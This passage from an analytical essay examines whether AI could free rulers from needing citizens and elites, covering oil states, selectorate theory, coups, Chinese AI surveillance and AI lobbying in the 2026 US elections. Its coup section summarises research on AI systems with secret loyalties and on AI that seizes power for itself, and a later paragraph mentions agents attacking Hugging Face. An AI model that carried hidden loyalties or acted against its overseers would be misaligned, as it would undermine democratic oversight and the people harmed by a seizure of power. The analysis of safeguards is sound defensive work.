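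Such comparisons can mislead, because the same history may make a country both autocratic and dependent on oil. A dictator who frightens off manufacturers, for example, will end up with an economy that exports little but oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in 2011 by following individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. If oil caused autocracy, countries should have become less democratic as they came to rely on it, compared with similar countries that did not. Haber and Menaldo found no such pattern, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy. Venezuela, for instance, became a democracy in 1958, when already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

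Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry, and Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil hindered moves towards democracy from about that time. Splitting data at a chosen date can make a weak pattern look strong, but there is a good reason for this date, because oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. On balance, the evidence is fairly good that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but much weaker that it destroys established democracies.

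It therefore matters who receives the profits from AI. A government that taxed AI companies lightly would still need its other taxpayers, much as the governments of oil-producing countries did before they nationalised the industry.

Rulers of oil states also differ in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to include Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

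Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to fear of revolution. The monarchy faced a Marxist-led rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on countries around the world. Movements that threatened to take over the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich countries but not in oil-poor ones. Rebellions with more limited aims had no such effect.

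This comparison also weakens the hope that AI will create so much wealth that even a mildly kind ruler might provide for everyone. If AI made an economy ten times larger, a tenth of its output would be enough to give everyone today's average income. But Equatorial Guinea's ruler could already have afforded far better health care for his people and did not provide it. Abundance may also be uneven. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could compete with people for land and energy, which would make food and housing more expensive even if most other things became cheaper.

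Fear of revolt might not protect people for much longer either. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous police could probably stop a rebellion like Oman's before it became dangerous. It would then have plenty of money for welfare but much less reason to provide it.

Norway is the usual example of an oil state that did well. When oil companies found its first large field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, fairly honest civil service. It has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with relatively strong democracies did not. Established democracies may therefore cope better with AI wealth too.

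But Norway has always needed its people. Oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue, most Norwegian adults work, and the army still conscripts young people. Norway's success is therefore weak evidence of how a democracy would fare if machines could replace workers, taxpayers and soldiers at the same time.

### Soldiers and voters

The need for soldiers has already risen and fallen once. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

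Ordinary people seem to have gained from the era of mass armies. In a study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilisation for war led governments to tax large fortunes more heavily. They argue that when a state conscripts the poor to fight, people think it fair to tax the rich more. Extending the vote had little effect on these taxes by itself.

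Mass armies and the vote are only loosely linked. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after many men who couldn't vote had fought in the First World War. But New Zealand had done the same in 1879 without a mass army, and Stalin raised one of the largest armies in history without holding a free election. Military service gave people a strong argument for the vote, but they still needed a political system in which that argument could succeed.

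The period after mass armies declined is more relevant to AI. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and most of western Europe followed after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers. But taxes on the rich fell. The top rate of American federal income tax was 70% in 1980 and is 37% now. Many other things helped lower it, including competition between countries for investment and a change in economic opinion.

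This supports the objection that voters will keep control as long as their institutions hold. Citizens who contributed nothing could still vote themselves a share of AI's income, as pensioners vote for their pensions today. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a government loses less by rolling back rights as it needs people less. The end of conscription doesn't show which side is right, because governments still needed the former conscripts as workers and taxpayers. The outcome would also depend on whether the officials and officers enforcing a rollback were still human.

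AI may damage democratic institutions well before it makes workers unnecessary. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, argues that the cost of training and running AI has further concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. It concludes that AI's combined effects on labour and capital may strain democracy unless governments gradually introduce policies to counter them.

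Voters may be slow to demand such policies. According to the same preprint, forecasts of which occupations AI threatens differ widely, and most people seem optimistic about AI's overall impact even though many fear for their jobs. If voters wait until AI has replaced most workers, they will have to ask for a share of its income without being able to threaten a strike.

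## Whether leaders still need other elites

A leader who no longer needed most of the population would still need a much smaller group to command the police, run the ministries and raise money. Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for 24 years, but when the army changed sides in December 1989, he had to flee within hours.

These elites limit what the leader can do, because he has to keep enough of them content. They are not necessarily on the public's side, and many of them share in what he takes. If AI could do their work, he might be able to ignore them too.

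### The price of loyalty

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) explains leaders' policies by how many supporters a leader needs and how easily the leader can replace them. The winning coalition is the group whose support a leader must keep to stay in power. Its members come from the selectorate, which is everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader and could join the coalition. In a presidential democracy, the selectorate is roughly all the voters and the winning coalition is about half of them. A military junta may depend on a dozen officers.

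A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash or an import monopoly, or with public goods that everyone enjoys. Suppose clean water costs 50 to provide and is worth 1 to each citizen. A leader with 20 essential supporters can give each one 2.5 by sharing out the 50 in cash, so he won't build the waterworks. A leader with a million essential supporters will build them, because 50 in cash is worth almost nothing when a million people share it. If AI made winning coalitions smaller, selectorate theory would predict worse public services as well as richer leaders.

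Suppose a dictator splits a budget of 100 equally among 20 essential supporters, so each gets 5. If AI replaces 15 of them, he can pay the other five the same as before and keep 75.

But the five might not settle for 5. A rival who also needed only five supporters could offer them 20 each. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the leader's defence is that he can promise his supporters a permanent place and the rival can't. Once the rival is in power he will choose his own favourites, so someone who defects to him has only a W/S chance of keeping a place, where W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate. The calculation is simple if we leave out public goods and revolutions and assume that next year's income is worth 90% of this year's. The yearly payment z that just keeps a supporter loyal is then given by

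10z = 100/W + 9(W/S)z

The left side is the value of receiving z every year. The right side is the value of the rival's best offer, which is an equal share of the whole budget this year and a W/S chance of z in every later year.

| Essential supporters (W) | People who could fill those places (S) | Payment to each | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.6 | 87 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 82 |
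| 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

If machines take over 15 of the jobs and the people who held them could still do the other five, the five remaining supporters are easy to replace and get even less than before. If nobody else can do those five jobs, each supporter gets 20 and the leader keeps nothing. Real supporters would rarely get that much, because plotting is dangerous. But the table suggests that a leader gains from automation only if he can also replace the people he still needs.

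### Objections to counting supporters

Selectorate theory focuses on how many supporters a leader needs and somewhat neglects what they want. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argues that insiders in some dictatorships can hold their leader accountable for going to war, and that civilian officials are more sceptical of force than the officers who run juntas. In personalist regimes, where one man controls appointments and the security services, nobody can reliably restrain him. She found that civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent than democracies. The Soviet Communist Party's leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, partly because of his risky decision to place nuclear missiles in Cuba, but no one in Saddam Hussein's government could remove him after he invaded Kuwait.

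Weeks's reasoning implies that a dictator who replaced his insiders with machines would become more dangerous to other countries. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because men who fight their way to absolute power are probably more aggressive to begin with. AI could remove the people who restrain aggressive leaders, but it wouldn't make a cautious leader aggressive.

The theory's main quantities, such as the size of North Korea's selectorate, are also hard to measure. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, questions whether the terms "selectorate" and "winning coalition" are much use in autocracies without meaningful rules for choosing a leader.

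Selectorate theory also predicts that shrinking an already small coalition makes coups rarer, since each member has more to lose. Marcum and Brown (2016), in *Overthrowing the "Loyalty Norm"*, expected the opposite, because a few people can coordinate against a leader more easily than many can. They examined coups between 1950 and 1999 and found that attempts and successes became more common as small coalitions shrank. A leader who cut his coalition from 20 to five could be in more danger, at least while those five still commanded soldiers. If machines did the fighting, the five might still coordinate easily but have no troops to use against him.

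### How insiders restrain leaders

Dictators have good reason to worry about the people around them. Svolik (2012) counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32.

Svolik distinguishes the problem of controlling the masses from the problem of sharing power with other elites. A dictator's allies can threaten to overthrow him if he takes more than his share, but they may be killed if the coup fails. He can therefore increase his power in small steps, none of which seems worth the risk of a coup, until he is too strong to remove. Regular meetings of a ruling council help the allies by letting them see what he is doing and share what they know.

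Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that a ruler has shared power only if breaking the arrangement would hurt him. Where courts and parliaments are weak, his allies need some armed force of their own to defend their share, but they could also use it to overthrow him. Weapons that only the ruler could control would remove this danger, but they would also remove his main reason for keeping the bargain, and his allies could lose everything they had been promised.

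Olson's stationary bandit is a single ruler with a monopoly on violence, but in most societies throughout history several groups have been able to fight. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) argues that such societies keep the peace by giving each powerful group a privilege that earns rents, such as control of a port or a bank. Fighting would reduce the rents, so the groups mostly refrain. The paper calls this a limited access order because the rents exist only if everyone else is kept out.

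The way factions share rents has to match the balance of force between them. Suppose that two factions share rents of 100 equally, and that a war would destroy 40 and leave the rest to the winner. If each is equally likely to win, each can expect 30 from fighting, so both prefer peace. If one faction then acquires AI that raises its chance of winning to 90%, it can expect 54 from a war and will no longer accept 50. Any division that gives it between 54 and 94 would be better for both factions than war, but they could easily fail to agree on one, especially if they disagree about how good the AI is.

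North and colleagues list new technology among the shocks that can force such a renegotiation. A ruler might manage it peacefully by handing out new privileges, such as licences to build data centres, but these would be valuable only if he kept ordinary firms out. AI could thus help preserve peace among elites while making them more predatory towards everyone else.

### Loyal or competent

In a 2011 model, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined why dictators so often appoint mediocre people. A competent minister can better judge whether a plot against the dictator would succeed, so he also knows when he would gain from betrayal. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

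Suppose a competent general would win a war 90% of the time but has a 20% chance of betraying the dictator, while a mediocre one would win 60% of the time and has a 2% chance of betraying him. In peacetime the mediocre general is safer, since the dictator has a 98% chance of surviving instead of 80%. If war is certain and a defeat would bring the dictator down, the competent general gives him a better chance of surviving, 72% against 59%. An AI commander as capable as the competent general and as loyal as the mediocre one would raise that chance to 88%.

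Neighbours have sometimes benefited when dictators chose loyalty over competence in their armies. Stalin purged much of his officer corps in 1937 and 1938, and the Red Army then suffered enormous losses against much smaller Finland. If AI let dictators have armies that were both loyal and competent, they could be more aggressive abroad. AI could also improve civilian government, because a dictator could take good advice on the economy without promoting a possible rival.

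### Which of their jobs could machines do?

Elites command troops, administer the state, provide expertise, supply money and lend a leader legitimacy. AI is likely to replace them in these roles at very different speeds.

AI has gone furthest in replacing elites' expertise. Claude's large share of Anthropic's research suggests that even rare technical skills are becoming easier to replace, although METR's caution about "well-specified tasks" applies at least as much to a finance ministry as to a laboratory. Administration should follow fairly closely, since officials spend much of their time reading files, applying rules and drafting replies. But senior officials also know things that may not be written down anywhere an AI system could read them, such as which provincial figures are made up.

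Command is harder to automate because it depends on obedience as well as judgement. A computer can already plan an attack, but a leader would need many reliable robots before he could ignore the people who carry it out.

AI profits might free a leader from depending on bankers and tycoons, but only if he controlled the companies that earned them. Otherwise he would depend on the companies' owners.

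Legitimacy may be the hardest thing for leaders to replace if they no longer rely on other elites. A judge who certifies an election result is useful to the winner because people believe she could have refused. An AI judge under the president's control would add no more legitimacy than a hand-picked human one. A leader with enough force might not care, but most prefer to be obeyed willingly because it takes fewer resources than coercion.

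### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Military coups are rare in such countries because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The paper argues that AI much more capable than today's could remove this protection in three ways.

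A leader could openly demand that AI systems obey him personally. He might do so without planning a coup, because obedient systems would help him get things done. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so the demand might sound reasonable, and in a crisis few people would have time to object. Designers would also struggle to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law.

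AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An executive at a leading AI company would be most likely to build them in, since automated research would let him change the systems without many employees noticing. Governments would test the systems they bought, but their own experts might be using weaker AI than the company does.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI capabilities. Rising costs are already reducing the number of organisations that can compete, and AI that speeds up its own development could extend the leading developer's advantage. Companies also have good safety reasons to withhold dangerous capabilities from the public, but doing so could leave a handful of executives or officials with far better hacking tools and political advice than anyone who might want to stop them.

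A coup might not require the whole army to be automated. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when the conspirators could keep other forces from intervening. But soldiers often stay in their barracks because they share the conspirators' aims or don't want to shoot fellow soldiers. They might be much more willing to shoot at robots that had surrounded their parliament. A partly automated army could therefore be less vulnerable than the comparison with past coups suggests.

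The paper recommends that developers forbid their AI systems from helping with coups, let independent groups test whether the rules work, and audit models for secret loyalties. Security measures should apply to senior executives too. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute, and give several independent organisations access to advanced capabilities. Governments should write these requirements into contracts and laws. They should also build technical expertise in both the legislature and the executive, buy military AI from several suppliers, and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They should avoid putting all frontier development into one national project unless other risks make it necessary.

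Buying from several suppliers would protect a country against a disloyal company, but not against a president whom all the suppliers' systems obeyed. To guard against such a president, the systems would have to refuse some orders or require several officials to agree, and armies are understandably reluctant to buy weapons that might refuse orders. A president could also use oversight to gain power, by putting his own allies in charge of an AI company to "prevent a coup". A legislature or court that he didn't control would be a safer overseer.

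Wide access could also arm the small groups that Fearon fears. Giving access to courts, legislators and rival developers seems better than either secrecy or open release.

The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But it argues that other safeguards would be hard for the leader to remove alone, and that the leader might never consider a coup without a clear opportunity. This is a good reason to adopt safeguards early, before anyone knows whom they will constrain.

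### What leverage do employees and boards keep?

Companies have winning coalitions too. Harvard Growth Lab's talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* applies selectorate theory to corporations, with voting shareholders as part of the selectorate. The chief executive of an AI company also needs its researchers, largest investors and compute suppliers.

Employees have had a lot of leverage so far. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company then decided not to renew it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. Staff who can force a company to take back its chief executive could presumably also force one out. However, OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to support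 Altman, since his dismissal threatened a sale of their shares.

AI might at first increase the leverage of the best researchers. If AI did nine tenths of a laboratory's work and a hundred people did the rest, ten times as much output would depend on each of them as before. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But researchers keep this leverage only while neither outsiders nor AI can do the remaining tenth. AI could learn to do it within a few model generations, and the laboratory would then no longer need them.

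Employees whose work is automated would lose the ability to strike, but they could keep some influence through what they know. A single employee who has seen an improper instruction can tell a regulator or a journalist. Forethought expects companies to restrict even their employees' access to the most dangerous capabilities, while executives might obtain exemptions by citing productivity or legal liability. Once AI does the research, perhaps no one outside the executive's circle would know what the systems have been told to do. A rule that several people must be able to see and approve changes to the most capable models would be a fairly easy way to preserve this kind of leverage, even after the company no longer needed those people's labour.

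Boards have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but that right was not enough for OpenAI's directors when the staff and the largest investor opposed them. Automation could help a board. AI systems designed to obey whoever legally held the office would keep working after a dismissal, and the departing executive couldn't take them to a competitor. If the systems obeyed the executive personally, the board's vote might change nothing. Directors would therefore need their own technical staff and the power to cut off an executive's access. Even that would achieve little at Meta, where Zuckerberg's special shares let him replace the directors.

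### Whom a leader would need instead

A leader who replaces generals with AI needs someone to supply it. Most governments would have to buy it abroad because so much of the world's compute is in the United States, and a foreign supplier could refuse updates or repairs. Even a superpower needs chip factories, power stations and engineers who understand the systems. By the logic of the table, a leader with 15 fewer generals but only one possible supplier might pay more for loyalty.

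Suppliers usually can't act against a leader as quickly as soldiers can. A general can arrest a president within hours, while a chip company can only stop deliveries, and the chips already installed will keep working for years. Open-weight models would further reduce the government's dependence on suppliers, because a developer can't switch off a copy running on the government's own machines. Suppliers are therefore likely to have more influence over a leader's long-term plans than over whether he stays in power in the short term, unless they sold him systems that are secretly loyal to them.

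AI systems may also act against a leader without anyone directing them to. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to gain power, but a dictator would find such behaviour alarming in systems that guarded his palace. Human officers have different opinions and can inform on each other, but if he replaced ten thousand of them with copies of one model, the copies would likely share the same flaw and might all fail him at once. Forethought considers the possibility that AI systems help someone take over a state and later seize power for themselves. A careful leader would use different models to monitor each other, or keep some humans in charge, whom he would then have to keep content.

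Rival elites will have AI too. One speaker in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships* describes censorship as a cat-and-mouse game in which citizens learn how the government is using a technology and adapt. Ministers and generals should be better at this than ordinary citizens, since they have more money and often know how the surveillance works. Their AI can be weaker than the leader's as long as it lets them discover his plans in time to stop him.

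### What China's experience suggests

The best evidence on AI and autocratic power comes from China and predates the current generation of models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. The data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. The paper found that unrest led local governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. It also found that firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers. Repression and innovation could therefore support each other for a long time.

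The study examines only crowds, though insiders remove far more dictators. But using machines to control crowds could weaken insiders indirectly. A ruler who relies on the army to put down protests has to give his generals money and weapons, which they can then use against him. If cameras and software prevent most protests from starting, he needs the generals less.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, gives a reason to doubt that AI will work so well for autocrats. Dictators have always had trouble finding out what people think, because frightened people keep quiet. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) says this is why such governments run secret opinion polls and set up petition systems. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that AI has the same problem, because repression leaves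 less useful information in its training data. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which AI censored less accurately where there had previously been more censorship and repression.

Autocrats can get around some of this data problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Margaret Roberts point out that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. AI censorship is also already useful despite its errors. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Weibo use it to scan text, images and video in real time and block sensitive material before it spreads. The same analysis accepts that the data problem remains.

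Yang's argument probably applies even more strongly to elites. A platform can learn what angry citizens write from billions of posts, but Svolik's data contain only 205 successful coups in six decades, and the plotters had strong reason to leave no record. An AI system that read every minister's messages might notice a careless conspirator, but it would have much more trouble identifying a disloyal minister who had learned to write like a loyal one.

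So far, Chinese leaders seem to be using AI to change which elites they depend on rather than to do without elites. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) notes that one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI firms that follow Xi's priorities and has disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that this is creating a new elite whose success depends on Xi, which would give Xi more freedom in dealing with the established elite, but says nobody yet knows how far this change will go.

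Weaker elites would not necessarily lead to more repression. Kaire's own research found that dictators with strong elites often attacked the opposition to reassure those elites that they would keep their position despite economic reforms. Mexico's presidents, for example, cracked down on opponents they had long tolerated. A leader who didn't fear elites wouldn't need to repress anyone to reassure them, but fewer people around him could stop him if he repressed people for other reasons.

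## How elites and institutions shape AI policy

Elites in a democracy can lobby officials, fund candidates or help to write the rules, so they rarely have to threaten a coup to get what they want. In AI policy, these rules help determine who may buy the best chips and who pays when a model causes harm.

### Why small groups often win

Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. If a rule took a dollar from each of 300 million Americans and split the money equally among five companies, each company would gain $60 million and would gladly pay for lobbyists. Each citizen would have so little at stake that they would rather let somebody else protest. Settlers on the American frontier benefited from the same imbalance when taxpayers paid for their army.

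Companies don't always win, because some of the people AI harms are, like the companies, a small group with a lot at stake. A data centre can raise electricity bills and noise in a single town, where residents can easily organise against it. Forty-three American cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The danger that AI could help someone build a biological weapon is spread across everybody, so no particular group has a strong reason to lobby against it.

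In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to gain control of the agencies that regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture. An industry can offer politicians money and votes, and it follows an agency's decisions much more closely than the public does. In return, it often wants protection from new competitors. Stigler pointed out that America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

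An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them, because they may depend on it for information or hope to work in it later. Segal notes that the leading AI companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so officials who want to test models for dangerous abilities may have to ask the companies how.

Regulatory capture can end. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones objected, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated them. Capture may also look different in AI. The airlines wanted regulation that kept competitors out, while many AI companies would be happy with hardly any regulation.

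In an early study from 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would leave AI with weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews are useful evidence of how companies try to shape policy, but they can't show how often companies succeed.

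The preprint *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* suggests that companies will try harder to influence policy as they invest more in fixed assets. If a state passes a law that a company dislikes, the company can move its software staff elsewhere but not its data centre, so owning one gives it more reason to fight the law. The government can also tax or regulate the data centre without fear that the company will move it.

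### Do the rich get the policies they want?

In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known attempt to measure who influences American policy. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, whom they called economic elites, and recorded which side powerful interest groups took. They then used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effects of the three groups' preferences.

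| Group | Estimated influence, each group considered alone | Estimated influence, all three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

A higher number means that the government's decisions followed the group's preferences more closely. The government adopted 18% of proposed policy changes that one in five affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four in five supported. Average citizens' support made almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for the other two groups' preferences. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

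The main difficulty is telling whose preferences policymakers are following, because affluent and average citizens want nearly the same things. Their support for the 1,779 policies has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page reduced the correlation to 0.78 by correcting for survey errors that affect both groups.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often affluent and middle-income people got their way on 1,779 policies. Majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or about 90%. On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87 times. Of the policy changes that only the affluent favoured, 37% were adopted, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured. The affluent did not always push policy to the right. For instance, they supported wider access to the abortion pill, while the middle opposed it.

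In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that people can get the policies they want without having any influence, if they happen to agree with those who do. This is a good reply for the 1,594 policies on which the groups agreed. It is less convincing for the 185 on which they disagreed, because a group that controlled policy should have won far more than 53% of the time.

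Bashir (2015) tested the regression on simulated data in which average citizens had substantial influence, with a true value of about 0.4. The regression still estimated their influence at almost zero in more than a fifth of his trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5% of his simulated data sets, the ones that most resembled the real data. Without this filter, and without another step that had shrunk the true values, the error occurred in fewer than 1% of trials. Gilens's reply is more convincing, because the filter selected cases in which average citizens' influence appeared weak by chance.

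In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) found a more serious problem in Gilens's earlier work, which was limited to policies where two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. The invented numbers below show how this limit can mislead.

| Proposals | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent like them more than the poor do | 20% | 30% |
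| Affluent like them more than the poor do | 40% | 40% |
| Affluent like them less than the poor do | 60% | 25% |
| Affluent like them less than the poor do | 80% | 35% |

Within each kind of proposal, a 20-point increase in support from the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But in an example of Simpson's paradox, the best straight line through all four rows is flat, as if the poor had no influence.

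In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much. In the table, the affluent still seem to have an advantage, since a proposal that 60% of the poor support does worse than one that 40% of them support if the affluent support the first one less. Enns replied that politicians don't have the data to compare the groups' support, so something else must explain the pattern. But even without polling data, politicians can hear more from affluent donors and neighbours.

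Ordinary Americans probably have some influence, and the affluent have somewhat more. Enns found that policy followed the preferences of the public as a whole, even after he accounted for interest groups. The gap in influence between income groups may not depend mainly on campaign donations. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a systematic review, found that the gap appears smaller in the United States than in other developed democracies, most of which rely less on private money in elections.

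This evidence doesn't measure the influence of the people who matter most in AI, the founders of AI companies and their investors. A family at the 90th income percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The founders and investors belong to the much smaller group of multimillionaires and billionaires. According to the Center for Political Studies, Page argues that this group wants quite different policies from average people.

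### AI money in the 2026 elections

OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. AI companies and their investors put far more into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit gives these totals for the elections:

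| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most visible success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

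After the defeat, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. He had already given $25 million earlier in the year. This is another example of the leverage researchers still have over their executives.

The industry's political spending achieved even less in November. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million through two campaign arms on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

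By then both groups had largely withdrawn from competitive races. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But HR NEWS notes that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, so candidates who criticised the industry may have won for other reasons.

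The super PACs may still have influenced politicians they never attacked. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might drop a bill, and spending records would not show it. But politicians may now be more afraid of appearing to side with technology companies, since dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against them.

American institutions also make it easier to block a law than to pass one. Supporters of AI regulation usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's approval, while opponents can usually block a bill with 41 senators. So Public First could win more elections than its rival and still fail to get a law passed.

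The two groups' spending also greatly understates the technology industry's political influence. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, almost four times as much as both groups combined, though he had many interests besides AI.

### Who gains from calling it a race?

Public institutions have their own interests in AI policy. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in 1971 that officials seek larger budgets because their pay and prestige tend to grow with the budget. An agency that describes AI as a race against China gives legislators a reason to increase its budget, and outsiders can't easily check that description if it relies on secret intelligence.

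This has happened before. In the late 1950s the US Air Force, which would operate most of America's new long-range missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union had far more such missiles than the Army or Navy believed. The Soviet Union turned out to have only four in service in 1961, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its budget for the 2026 fiscal year. Drones have proved very useful in Ukraine, so the request alone doesn't show that the Pentagon exaggerated the threat. Legislators can also gain authority. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips, much as it can block arms sales.

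Countries compete in several AI races at once, so an institution can easily find one that its country seems to be losing. Heather West of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Kliment of GZERO Media that she thinks the United States is ahead in building the most capable models, China in getting people around the world to use its models, and Europe in regulation. An American official who wants money can point to the spread of Chinese models, and a Chinese official can point to the most capable American ones.

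Talk of a race seems to persuade voters less than it persuades legislators. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated where the party most needed it to. The same slogan can also be used to support opposite policies, as in the argument over selling American chips to China.

### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, had a lot to gain from selling to China. According to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. After the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, which halted sales and led Nvidia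 to write down $4.5 billion.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump to change course. He argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, who would gain customers and money for research. Opponents replied that more chips would help Chinese companies train better models, some of which the Chinese military might use.

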